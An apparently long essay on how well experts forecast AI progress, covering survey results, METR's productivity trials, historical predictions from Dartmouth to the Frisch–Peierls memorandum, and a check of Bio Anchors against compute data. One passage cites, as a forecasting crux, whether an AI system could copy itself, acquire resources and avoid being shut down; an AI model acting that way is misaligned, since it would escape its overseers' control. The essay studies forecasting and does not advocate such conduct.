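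*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post, also argues that even the slow scenario is extremely ambitious and describes something close to general intelligence. A person who expects AI to stagnate must therefore pick the slow scenario as the nearest option. One reader replied that the scenario is less ambitious than that, because AI does some tasks in these jobs without replacing the people. On either reading, the list needs a fourth entry for the remaining possibilities. Support theory suggests that people will pay too little attention to an outcome without its own description, and this survey did not even offer the remaining possibilities as an option.

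The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) used the scenarios differently in a 2026 survey, telling participants to assume one and forecast what would follow. These forecasts have the same form as $P(T \mid R)$ in the fixed-resources scenarios, with a written scenario in place of $R$. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity.

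| By | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The median expert expected Americans to report cybercrime losses of \$46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and \$70 billion if it is rapid. These answers show how much experts think the pace of AI matters, but not whether either scenario led them to a good forecast. That is because only one of the scenarios can happen, so half of the forecasts can never be scored, and no comparison group forecast cybercrime losses without reading about AI.

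### Developers who expected a speed-up

People who know the work well can also expect too much from AI. METR tested this in a randomised trial in early 2025, published as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of about five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI tools. When AI was allowed, most programmers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

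Before starting, the programmers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24 per cent. METR also asked outside specialists. Economists predicted a cut of 39 per cent, and machine-learning experts predicted 38 per cent. The tasks instead took 19 per cent longer with AI.

The programmers didn't notice, and afterwards estimated that AI had saved them 20 per cent of their time. The screen recordings suggest that they had overlooked the time spent writing prompts, waiting, and checking the AI's suggestions, fewer than half of which they accepted. Like the students in the planning experiments, they may have imagined the work without interruptions. Their misjudgement afterwards is also a reason to distrust other self-reports of AI's benefits, including the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported.

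Sixteen people working on familiar projects are a special case, since experts who already know a program well have little to gain from a tool that lacks that knowledge. The estimate was also imprecise. METR's 95 per cent interval ran from 2 to 39 per cent more time, so the slowdown may have been slight, but the predicted time savings lie well outside that interval.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools and more programmers, and described the results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial took 18 per cent less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. New recruits took 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate how much time AI saves. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and between 30 and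 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks from the experiment because they might have to do them without it. These were presumably the tasks AI would have helped with most.

METR thinks AI was probably speeding up programmers more by early 2026 than a year earlier. If the returning programmers' 18 per cent is close to the truth, their original prediction of 24 per cent was too high for the tools they had then but nearly right for those they got within a year. During much the same period, the LEAP experts underestimated how well AI would do on benchmarks. The errors may differ because a benchmark problem arrives complete and a computer can mark the answer, while the programmers had to fit the AI's code into a large project and satisfy its reviewers. A forecaster may therefore underestimate what AI can do on a well-defined problem but overestimate how much that ability will help in someone's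 job.

### What eight weeks of argument changed

Josh Rosenberg and colleagues tested whether forecasters who disagree about imagined futures move closer after hearing each other out. Their FRI report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), describes an "adversarial collaboration", a project in which opponents work together on the question that divides them. The team recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't. All the worried participants were experts on the subject, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. For eight weeks in 2023, both groups read background material, discussed it, and looked for cruxes.

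The two groups forecast the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause human extinction or a collapse from which humanity could never recover. The worried group's median fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. The worried group's median was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end. Rosenberg and colleagues found little sign that the participants had misunderstood one another. Participants could explain the other side's arguments but weren't persuaded by them.

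The participants were most interested in cruxes that would have answers by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. To compare cruxes, the researchers calculated how much each answer could be expected to narrow the gap between the groups. For example, if a question has a 10 per cent chance of a yes, and a yes would bring the groups 10 percentage points closer while a no would change nothing, the expected narrowing is one point. One of the strongest cruxes had an expected narrowing of about one point, out of a gap of about 20 points.

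The search for cruxes found specific questions that both sides considered relevant, but these explained little of the disagreement. The groups expected similar things before 2030 and disagreed about what would follow. The sceptics generally thought that very powerful AI would take longer to arrive and that people would have time to respond to its dangers. The groups' estimates were closer for a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability was 30 per cent and the worried group's was 40 per cent. Much of the dispute was apparently about speed, so a month-by-month scenario that stops in 2030 would leave out most of what divides them.

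None of these projects isolates how imagining a scenario affects the accuracy of forecasts. The collaboration had no group that argued without looking for cruxes, and none that worked through a shared scenario, so it can't show which kind of discussion helps. AI Impacts assigns its question wordings at random, but nobody will know for years which wording produced more accurate dates. The tournament and METR's trial had outcomes to check, but their participants could use any forecasting method they liked. AI Impacts could run a partial test on its own data, because it has asked since 2016 about dozens of narrower milestones, some of which AI has reached. Scoring those forecasts separately for each answer format would show whether the format that produces later dates also produces less accurate ones.

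## Historical cases in which experts did more or less than was imagined

Nobody can check whether Kokotajlo's five projects would have worked, but we know how some older imagined projects turned out. We can compare what people imagined with what happened, and look for the step in their reasoning that made them right or wrong.

### Ten researchers for one summer

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for funds to bring ten people together for two months to study how to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They promised "a significant advance" on one or more of these problems if a carefully selected group worked on them together. The proposal has become a standard example of overconfidence, but an article from the University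 of Sydney (2024) overstates this when it describes the scientists as convinced that they could solve machine intelligence in a single summer.

The group hardly worked together. The Rockefeller Foundation gave only half the money requested, according to Hertog in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine. People came at different times and mostly worked on their own projects, and McCarthy admitted fifty years later that the collaboration had fallen short of expectations. He also recalled important progress from that period, especially the Logic Theory Machine, a program by Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon that proved theorems in logic. But those three had begun it before the summer, so it is weak evidence of what ten people could achieve together in two months.

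McCarthy hoped for more than the proposal promised. Hertog quotes him as expecting to have a model of a thinking machine nearly ready to program by the summer of 1956. His optimism likely came from a view stated in the proposal, that although computers might be too slow and small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, the major obstacle was that nobody knew how to write programs that took full advantage of them.

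That judgment now looks doubtful. The IBM 704, a leading computer of the time, could do about 12,000 floating-point additions per second. At that speed, the $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP used to train GPT-3 would take about 800 billion years. Someone may yet find a program that needs far less computation, but the methods that eventually worked depended heavily on computing power, which the proposal treated as secondary.

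Later forecasts by two of the Dartmouth participants were clearer failures. According to the University of Sydney article, Simon claimed in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years, and Minsky claimed in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation". Simon had also predicted a computer chess champion within ten years, but it took about forty.

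### The Summer Vision Project

*The Summer Vision Project* (Papert, 1966) is a July 1966 plan for summer workers at MIT to build "a significant part of a visual system". Their programs would divide a camera picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", describe each region, and finally name the objects. The goal for July was to analyse pictures of non-overlapping balls, bricks and cylinders on a plain background. In August the workers would move on to objects like batteries and cigarette packs with writing on them, and then to tools and cups.

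Papert chose vision partly because the work could be divided, and he split it into ten parts and assigned each to named people. One of the early parts was a program to find connected regions with constant surface properties. In a picture of a plainly coloured brick, each face is such a region. In a picture of a cup with a shadow across it, a region of constant colour may be part of the cup, the shadow or the table, and a program may need to know something about cups to tell which. Papert saw some of this difficulty, since he wrote that separating objects from background would take considerable analysis of shape and surface, but he allowed only weeks for it.

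Three years later, Minsky and Papert's *1968–1969 Progress Report* (1969) still described their group's work on computer vision in detail. Leslie Lamport, who wrote some of the original programs, says in *Summer Vision Programs* that he does not remember the document describing them, and that it is "of no technical interest". Programs that could recognise a wide range of everyday objects in ordinary photographs arrived only with neural networks such as AlexNet in 2012.

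The planning fallacy can't explain an error this large. Students took 1.6 times as long as they expected to finish their theses, whereas the August goals took about 46 years instead of two months, nearly 300 times as long. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) distinguish goals that need only "grind", meaning a lot of work and money, from goals that need an insight nobody has had yet. People can estimate grind fairly well, but they can hardly predict when someone will have an insight. Armstrong and Sotala therefore accept a forecast based on grind only if the forecaster has made a good case that no insight is missing. Papert's division of labour made vision look like grind, but listing the parts of a problem doesn't show that anyone knows how to solve each one.

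### The worm's 302 neurons

Armstrong and Sotala thought that forecasts of whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain and simulating it on a computer, were among the few to argue convincingly that the remaining work would take effort but no new insights. The roundworm *C. elegans* is the obvious test, as the commenter who priced a worm simulation at three dollars pointed out. Biologists published a nearly complete map of the connections between its 302 neurons in 1986. A reader of that map might well have expected a working simulation within a few years.

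Progress has been much slower. In 2024 Mengdi Zhao and colleagues published one of the most complete models so far, which simulates 136 of the worm's neurons and a body with 96 muscle cells. The simulated worm wriggles towards food on a zigzag path, much like a real one. The researchers had to adjust the strengths of the connections between neurons until the model's activity resembled recordings from living worms. The model reproduces one kind of behaviour, but a real worm also learns, mates and lays eggs.

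The map of the worm's neurons leaves out much of the information needed for a simulation. It shows which neurons are connected, but not how strongly one affects another, and it doesn't always show whether the effect is to excite or inhibit. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons one at a time in living worms and recorded how others responded. The signals differed from predictions based on the map, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they aren't connected to.

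In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated more than 125,000 neurons of an adult fruit fly's brain, about 400 times as many as the worm C. elegans has, using a wiring map and a very simple model of each neuron. When they activated the simulated neurons that sense sugar, the model correctly identified neurons that a real fly needs to start feeding. So the number of neurons isn't the main difficulty, and wiring alone can answer some questions about a brain. But the model had no body, didn't learn, and left out internal states such as hunger. People who expected to simulate a whole animal from its wiring map assumed that the map contained nearly all the relevant information, which was false for the worm.

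### Rutherford and Szilard

In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone looking for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". His reasoning was sound for the experiments he knew. His colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. A proton with 0.25 million electronvolts of energy could release about 17 million, but only about one proton in a billion hit a nucleus in the right way. The energy released was therefore

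$$\frac{17}{0.25 \times 10^{9}} \approx 7 \times 10^{-8}$$

of the energy supplied, or less than a ten-millionth.

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in The Times and looked for a way to overcome Rutherford's objection. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could start two more, and the process would keep itself going. Rutherford had assumed in his calculation that an experimenter has to supply the energy for every hit, but a chain reaction makes this unnecessary.

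Szilard didn't know which element would work, and he spent years looking without finding one. The idea became practical only after Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered the fission of uranium in December 1938. Rutherford had been right about every method known in 1933, but he had no law of nature that ruled out others. A forecaster in 1933 could reasonably have given atomic power within ten years a low probability, but could not reasonably have called it impossible.

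### The Frisch–Peierls memorandum

By early 1940 physicists had given several reasons why a uranium bomb wouldn't work. Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, an isotope that absorbs too many neutrons for a chain reaction. Mixing the uranium with water slows the neutrons and makes them more effective, but each step of the reaction then takes about a ten-thousandth of a second, so the bomb would burst its container before releasing much more energy than ordinary explosives.

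These objections concerned natural uranium, which is only 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Niels Bohr had argued that this rare isotope was the one slow neutrons split. Reed's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (2025) recounts that around February 1940, Otto Frisch asked his colleague Rudolf Peierls what would happen in a large piece of pure uranium-235. Both were refugees at the University of Birmingham. The British authorities classed them as enemy aliens and let them work on nuclear physics because it seemed less sensitive than radar. Peierls had recently published a formula for the critical mass, the smallest amount of material in which a chain reaction keeps going, but hadn't put any numbers into it. According to *The atomic bomb* (2026), he and Frisch were also building on Szilard's ideas.

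Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, worked out the answer from a few assumptions. A neutron travels an average distance $\ell$, its mean free path, before it hits a nucleus:

$$\ell = \frac{1}{n\sigma}$$

Here $n$ is the number of nuclei per cubic centimetre and $\sigma$ is the cross-section, the target area that each nucleus presents. They assumed that almost every collision splits a nucleus and releases 2.3 new neutrons, and that neutrons hardly ever just bounce off. Peierls's formula then gives a critical radius of $0.8\,\ell$. They took $\sigma$ to be $10^{-23}$ square centimetres, which physicists call 10 barns, and the density to be 15 grams per cubic centimetre:

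$$\ell = \frac{1}{3.8 \times 10^{22} \times 10^{-23}} \approx 2.6 \text{ cm} \qquad r = 0.8 \times 2.6 \approx 2.1 \text{ cm}$$

Frisch and Peierls calculated that a critical sphere of uranium-235 would weigh about 600 grams, and they suggested a bomb of about one kilogram. A fast neutron travels 2.6 centimetres in a few billionths of a second, so they expected much of the energy to be released before the bomb flew apart. They estimated that 100,000 separating tubes could produce 100 grams of nearly pure uranium-235 a day, enough for one such bomb every ten days.

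In 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated the critical mass of uranium-235 at about 600 grams. The real critical mass is 46 kilograms, 77 times their figure. *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (Mark Chadwick, 2021) traces how the estimate changed as physicists measured the fission cross-section.

| Estimate | Fission cross-section | Critical mass |
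|---|---|---|
| Frisch and Peierls, 1940 | 10 barns | 0.6 kg |
| British committee, 1941, "most likely" | 2 barns | 9 kg |
| British committee, 1941, "pessimistic" | 1.5 barns | 43 kg |
| Los Alamos laboratory, 1943 | 1.5 barns | 60 kg |
| Modern value | 1.24 barns | 46 kg |

Physicists still argue about where Frisch and Peierls got their figure of 10 barns for fission. *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026) calls it an invention, twenty times larger than the value known in 1940. *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass* (2024) defends it as not unreasonable at the time. Mark Chadwick thinks the choice was influenced by a Paris measurement of 10 to 11 barns for natural uranium, which covered all collisions rather than fission alone.

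An American measurement by Merle Tuve implied only about 0.4 barns for fission. Frisch and Peierls seem not to have known about it, although they knew the paper that reported it. This was probably lucky. In their method every length is proportional to the mean free path, so the critical mass varies as $1/\sigma^3$. With Tuve's value and everything else unchanged, they would have found

$$0.6 \text{ kg} \times \left(\frac{10}{0.4}\right)^{3} \approx 9{,}400 \text{ kg}$$

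At 100 grams a day, their plant would have needed more than 250 years to make that much, so they might well have concluded that nobody could build a bomb.

Even with the correct cross-section, they would have calculated about 300 kilograms, because they had ignored scattering. Neutrons that bounce off nuclei take longer to escape, so a smaller sphere is enough. Ignoring this made their estimate of the critical mass too large, which partly offset their incorrect cross-section, which had made it far too small.

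The conclusion held only partly through luck, because it required only that the critical mass be small enough for a factory to produce and an aeroplane to carry. The estimate of 600 grams was too low, but a cautious reader could have multiplied it by a hundred and still got a feasible 60 kilograms. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) also judges the analysis "fundamentally sound", despite the wrong critical mass.

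Other physicists could also find the mistake. The government set up a committee to examine the memorandum, and one of its members, James Chadwick, saw that 10 barns was much too high. He suspected that Tuve's value was too low, since a uranium nucleus has a geometric area of about 1.7 barns, and he started new measurements in Liverpool with Frisch. The committee reported in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, and Chadwick told American visitors that with pure uranium-235 there was a 99 per cent chance of an explosive reaction. Kokotajlo's critics had no formula to correct like the one for critical mass, which connects the bomb project's inputs to its result.

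The project would have failed as Frisch and Peierls described it. A kilogram of uranium-235 is far below the real critical mass and would not have exploded. Their method of separating the isotopes, which relied on the heavier molecules drifting away from a hot surface, did not work for the uranium gas they had in mind, and the Americans built a huge electromagnetic plant and other facilities instead. A historian quoted in Popp's *Langsame oder schnelle Neutronen?* puts the American effort at two billion dollars and over 300,000 workers. Frisch and Peierls were right that a bomb was possible but greatly underestimated how hard it would be to build. Their memorandum was useful because it focused on the right material and identified quantities that others could measure, and experts could then replace the parts of the plan that didn't work.

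### Two tons or a pineapple

Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist of Germany's uranium project, gave very different figures for the critical mass at different times. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* (Gottstein, 2016) collects them. In 1942 Heisenberg reportedly told an inventor that a few kilograms would start a chain reaction, and told a field marshal that a bomb to destroy London would be about the size of a pineapple. An anonymous report to the army that spring, which Gottstein says is thought to rely on Heisenberg's estimate, gave 10 to 100 kilograms. On 6 August 1945, while interned at Farm Hall in England, Heisenberg heard about Hiroshima and doubted that the bomb was nuclear, because he thought the Americans would have needed two tons of uranium-235. The chemist Otto Hahn reminded him that he used to say 50 kilograms.

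The physicist Hans Bethe traced the two tons to prewar estimates that treated a neutron's path as a random walk. For example, if each fission leads to two more, about 80 doublings produce $2^{80} \approx 10^{24}$ fissions, enough for a large explosion. In a random walk of 80 steps, a neutron and its descendants end up about $\sqrt{80} \approx 9$ steps from where they started. If each step is 4 centimetres, the sphere would need a radius of 36 centimetres to contain them and would weigh about 3.6 tonnes.

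This is nearly 80 times too much, about as far off as the memorandum's 600 grams but in the other direction. The mistake is to assume that a typical line of descendants must stay inside for all 80 steps. Each fission releases about two and a half neutrons, so the reaction can grow even if more than half of them escape. The random walk therefore gives a size that is certainly large enough, but not the smallest that would work.

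Historians disagree about whether Heisenberg believed the larger figure. Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of an Allied mission to investigate German research, claimed in 1947 that the Germans hadn't understood the difference between a reactor and a bomb. Bethe instead argued, in a passage quoted in *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)*, that Heisenberg can't have been working on a bomb, because he lacked critical information that he could have derived if he had tried. Bethe based this on two explanations that Heisenberg gave at Farm Hall, the first completely wrong and the second, about a week later, correct.

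Meyer and Schwarz, in *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present*, found that Heisenberg stopped before calculating a critical mass in his report to the army from 1939 and 1940, although he could easily have done so. They also suggest that he gave a figure of two tons at Farm Hall to hide what he knew, hoping to bargain with that knowledge later. Gottstein thinks it more likely that Heisenberg had forgotten, but Gottstein had worked for many years at Heisenberg's institute and wrote partly to defend him. Popp and de Klerk (2023), in *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*, go further than Bethe and maintain that the Germans did no work on a bomb at all. The dispute has sometimes been bitter, as when the historian Paul Lawrence Rose, in *Heisenberg, the bomb and the historical record*, accused fellow historian Mark Walker of distorting the record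 in a review of his book.

If the figures from 1942 are genuine, the Germans had a better estimate of the critical mass than the British had started with, and still decided against a bomb. Gottstein attributes the decision to cost and time. By 1941 Heisenberg believed that a bomb was possible in principle but would take many years, and that it was probably beyond Germany's enemies too. He was right about Germany, but he seems to have misjudged how much work and money the United States would put into the project, which he could not have learned from calculating the critical mass.

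If Heisenberg really believed that a bomb needed two tons of uranium-235, the bigger problem was that he never finished the calculation, so nobody could improve it. Frisch and Peierls also got the number wrong, but they wrote it down with their assumptions, and other people improved it within about a year.

### General relativity from a falling apple

We can't compare some imagined feats with a real outcome, but we can check parts of them against known science. In *That Alien Message* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a very intelligent human race that receives a few simple images from beings in another universe. The humans study the images for many years, work out the physics of the other universe and eventually outwit the beings. Yudkowsky used the story to argue that a superintelligence could learn far more from a little data than we expect. He claimed that a superintelligence connected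 to a webcam would have thought of general relativity, at least as one hypothesis, by the third frame of a falling apple.

The blogger titotal examined this claim in 2023, in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, and concluded that the frames contain far too little information. Two simple calculations support this. Three frames give three positions of the apple, and constant acceleration is described by

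$$y = a + bt + ct^2$$

which has three unknown constants. Any three positions fit it exactly, so nothing is left over to test even whether the acceleration is constant. The second calculation concerns the difference between Einstein's theory and Newton's. Near the Earth's surface, the corrections are of the order of

$$\frac{GM}{Rc^2} \approx 7 \times 10^{-10}$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant, $M$ and $R$ are the Earth's mass and radius, and $c$ is the speed of light. Over a fall of one metre this comes to about a nanometre, while a pixel of a webcam image might cover a millimetre, a million times more.

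Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that he didn't say the frames would prove general relativity, or even make it the leading hypothesis. A mind working through mathematically simple theories might reach the theory early, and a picture also contains shadows, colours and bent blades of grass, which give further clues about physics.

This reply saves the literal claim but makes it much less impressive. If the superintelligence reaches general relativity by listing simple theories, it could have done so before anyone switched on the camera, and its list would also contain a vast number of false theories that fit the frames equally well. To pick out the true one, it would need measurements that distinguish between them. Readers of the story can easily overlook this because they already know which theory is right. A more intelligent reasoner can use more of the information in an image, but it can't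 recover a nanometre difference that the camera never recorded.

### How famous mistakes mislead

Writers keep returning to these cases, apart from the apple, because somebody was strikingly wrong, or strikingly right when others were wrong. Suppose experts dismissed 1,000 proposed inventions and were mistaken about ten. A writer who collects mistaken dismissals will have ten good stories, and readers will conclude that experts lack imagination. The 990 correct dismissals leave no stories because nothing happened. Another writer could fill a book with failed promises and leave readers with the opposite impression. We can learn from such cases that both kinds of mistake happen and how they come about, but not how often.

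Retelling distorts the sample further. People have retold Dartmouth's prediction of a "significant advance" as a plan to solve machine intelligence in a summer. Scholars also tend to choose well-known cases. Armstrong's *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* introduces a study of five, including Dartmouth and Searle's Chinese Room. One of the study's lessons is that experts are generally overconfident. They may be, but famous predictions are a poor sample for estimating how common overconfidence is.

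A larger collection of predictions helps if its compilers don't select for memorable errors. Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which two researchers had gathered through a systematic literature search. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. The dates often differed by fifty years or more, so many must be wrong no matter when such AI arrives. About a third of the predictions labelled as coming from experts, 21 out of 62, put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after they were made. The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed a similar pattern.

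They also tested the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Of 55 predictions by people whose life expectancy the researchers could estimate, only 12 fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, so the data give the theory little support.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding was that experts' predictions look the same as other people's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that this rested on a misread spreadsheet. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently identified experts using a column that recorded how each prediction had been reached, in which one possible entry was "expert authority". Some people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were therefore counted as experts for one prediction and as non-experts for another. Both authors accepted the correction. Armstrong then compared four groups, including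 researchers who work specifically on AGI.

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong warned that the data are extremely sparse. The AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect human-level AI in 10 to 25 years. They may have learned something from working on the problem, or optimists may be more likely to choose such work, as with the staff of AI companies.

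AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* notes that the distribution of predictions can be informative even if most individual predictions are wrong. It also finds that older predictions, except the very earliest, are distributed much like newer ones. This is weak evidence that forecasters weren't learning much from events, at least during the period the data cover.

Even this database can't show whether people overestimate AI researchers more often than they underestimate them. A prediction of human-level AI for 1985 had failed by 1986, but nobody can show that a prediction of 2150 is too late until such AI exists. Every prediction that had failed by 2012 was therefore too early, regardless of how many of the others turn out to be too late.

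Armstrong and Sotala's database contains mainly predictions that people chose to publish, and those with exciting predictions may be more eager to publish. Several public forecasts from before 1980 named dates that passed without human-level AI. But in the early 1970s the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many people as had made those forecasts, and most of the computer scientists he asked apparently didn't expect human-level AI by 2014. The database counts his whole survey as a single prediction.

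## Scenario forecasts checked against events from 2020 to 2026

Some imagined AI futures include dates that have now passed. Cotra's Bio Anchors made assumptions about how fast computing power and algorithms would improve after 2020. Kokotajlo has written two stories, one covering 2022 to 2026 and the other, *AI 2027*, beginning in 2025.

### Effective compute since 2020

In February 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, asked why the Bio Anchors date now looks about twenty years too late. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who graded a later version of the model. In that version, Tom Davidson had added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. Crox compared the assumptions of both versions with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and its projections for the next few years.

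| Growth per year | Forecast | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

The 2.8 is the forecast for effective compute divided by the forecast for algorithms. Cotra and Davidson were close to right about spending and chip prices, so they more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. They left out the growing length of training runs, which made their forecasts slightly less accurate. About three-quarters of the error, measured in orders of magnitude, came from the forecast for algorithms.

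Small differences in yearly growth compound quickly. Going from GPT-3 to $10^{35}$ FLOP requires an increase of about 11.5 orders of magnitude, which takes 21 years at 3.6-fold yearly growth and 11 years at 10.7-fold. Cotra's date was later than 2041 because she expected growth to slow once spending approached its ceiling. Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model and got a forecast of AGI in 2030.

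Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress came mainly from one paper, which retrained six image-recognition networks from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet. The newest needed 44 times less than AlexNet itself, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months, or 1.7-fold progress a year. Cotra assumed slower progress because researchers can aim directly at a simple benchmark, but not at a transformative task that no system can yet do. Her adjustment accounts for about a third of the error in her figure, and the choice of evidence accounts for the rest.

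Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet had become an easy task, with little left to improve. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress is faster on hard tasks, such as advancing the best language models, than on easy ones, sometimes by a factor of ten. Cotra had said that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model, and that readers might want to change her number.

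Two critics had noticed the weak point. The blogger nostalgebraist remarked that the figure rested on a single paper about image classifiers, but mainly to support a separate objection about Moore's law. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. He also complained that she had used single values instead of ranges for algorithmic progress and chip prices. With ranges, the model would have given more probability to early dates. It gave less than 10 per cent to dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026.

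Crox and Alexander could check only half of the model, the growth in effective compute. Nobody has yet been able to check how much compute a transformative system needs. Alexander calls the 2050s date wrong because most forecasters now expect AGI sooner, but this compares the date with opinion rather than with an event. The 2030 result also shows only that Cotra's compute requirement, combined with the new growth figures, matches current expectations, which could be wrong.

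### Was it one bad number or a bad method?

Alexander finds the story encouraging, because correcting one or two numbers would have made the forecast look prescient. He also thinks the stranger anchors did no harm. The highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and keeping only the human-brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the estimate.

A critic replied on an online forum that this is no defence. Suppose a government economist predicts growth of 2.5 per cent, with a low case in which the economy vanishes because of the Second Coming and a high case in which aliens share their technology. The extremes may cancel out, but the prime minister would have good reason to doubt the rest of the forecast. The critic accepts that people can often get a decent answer by multiplying rough guesses. If each of five guesses is wrong by about a factor of two in a random direction, the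 product is typically wrong by a factor of

$$2^{\sqrt{5}} \approx 4.7$$

But this works only if every guess has some connection to reality, and the critic doubts that the anchors do.

This is a strong objection to Cotra's compute requirement, but it doesn't explain the error Crox found. Researchers can measure algorithmic progress, and Cotra went wrong by relying on too little evidence about it.

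They also disagree about whether AI progress since 2020 has followed the path Cotra expected. From 2024, developers got large gains by letting models compute for longer before answering (test-time compute). The critic points out that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with at most about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before. Much of the improvement therefore came from something Cotra's model didn't include. Yudkowsky had made the same objection to Bio Anchors, arguing that new methods would make its calculations irrelevant. Alexander sees only a small kink in an otherwise predictable trend. Another participant added that long computations soon cost more than hiring a person, so test-time compute can't replace bigger training runs for long.

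It is hard to settle this with effective compute, because almost any invention can be counted as an increase in it. Once a new method exists, an analyst can estimate how much extra computation the old methods would have needed to do as well, and count that as algorithmic progress. "Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress" and "a new method overtook her model" may then describe the same events. The critic concludes that Yudkowsky's forecast was much better than Cotra's. Yudkowsky correctly expected opinion to move to earlier dates, but his argument gave no numbers to score, and AGI has not arrived.

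### How far along the trillion-fold scale?

Outside estimates put the training compute of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at around $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. That is 3.2 OOMs more than GPT-3 took five years earlier, on a scale where Kokotajlo's Compute Fairy adds twelve. Effective compute rose further:

$$10.7^{5} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{5} \qquad 10.7^{6} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{6}$$

or about five OOMs by 2025 and six by 2026, if growth continued at the same rate.

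In his reply to the reviewer of *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo said that six OOMs would have made much the same point as twelve, though three would have been too few. Six OOMs would mean about $10^{29}$ FLOP. The leading developers have reached roughly that amount of effective compute, so we can compare his smaller scenario with the AI systems of 2026. These systems can do many programming tasks that take a skilled person hours, and they do a growing share of the work at AI companies. But people still direct that work, and nothing comparable to the industrial revolution has happened.

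Anyone who was 90 per cent confident in 2021 that six OOMs would be enough should probably be a little less confident now. The change should be small because the fairy gives every laboratory and student the extra computation at once and five years to use it, while only a handful of companies have actually reached this level, and only recently. Their raw compute is still more than two OOMs short of $10^{29}$ FLOP, and better algorithms make up the difference.

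How far they have come depends heavily on the estimate of algorithmic progress. With raw compute growing 3.6-fold a year for six years, different estimates give these totals:

| Algorithmic progress per year | Rise in effective compute, 2020–2026 |
|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (Cotra) | 4.0 OOMs |
| 1.7-fold (the AlexNet paper) | 4.7 OOMs |
| 3.0-fold (Epoch AI) | 6.2 OOMs |
| 5.0-fold | 7.5 OOMs |

The last row is a hypothetical case, but a modest one given how much the measurements vary from task to task. Even the raw figures are uncertain because companies rarely publish them.

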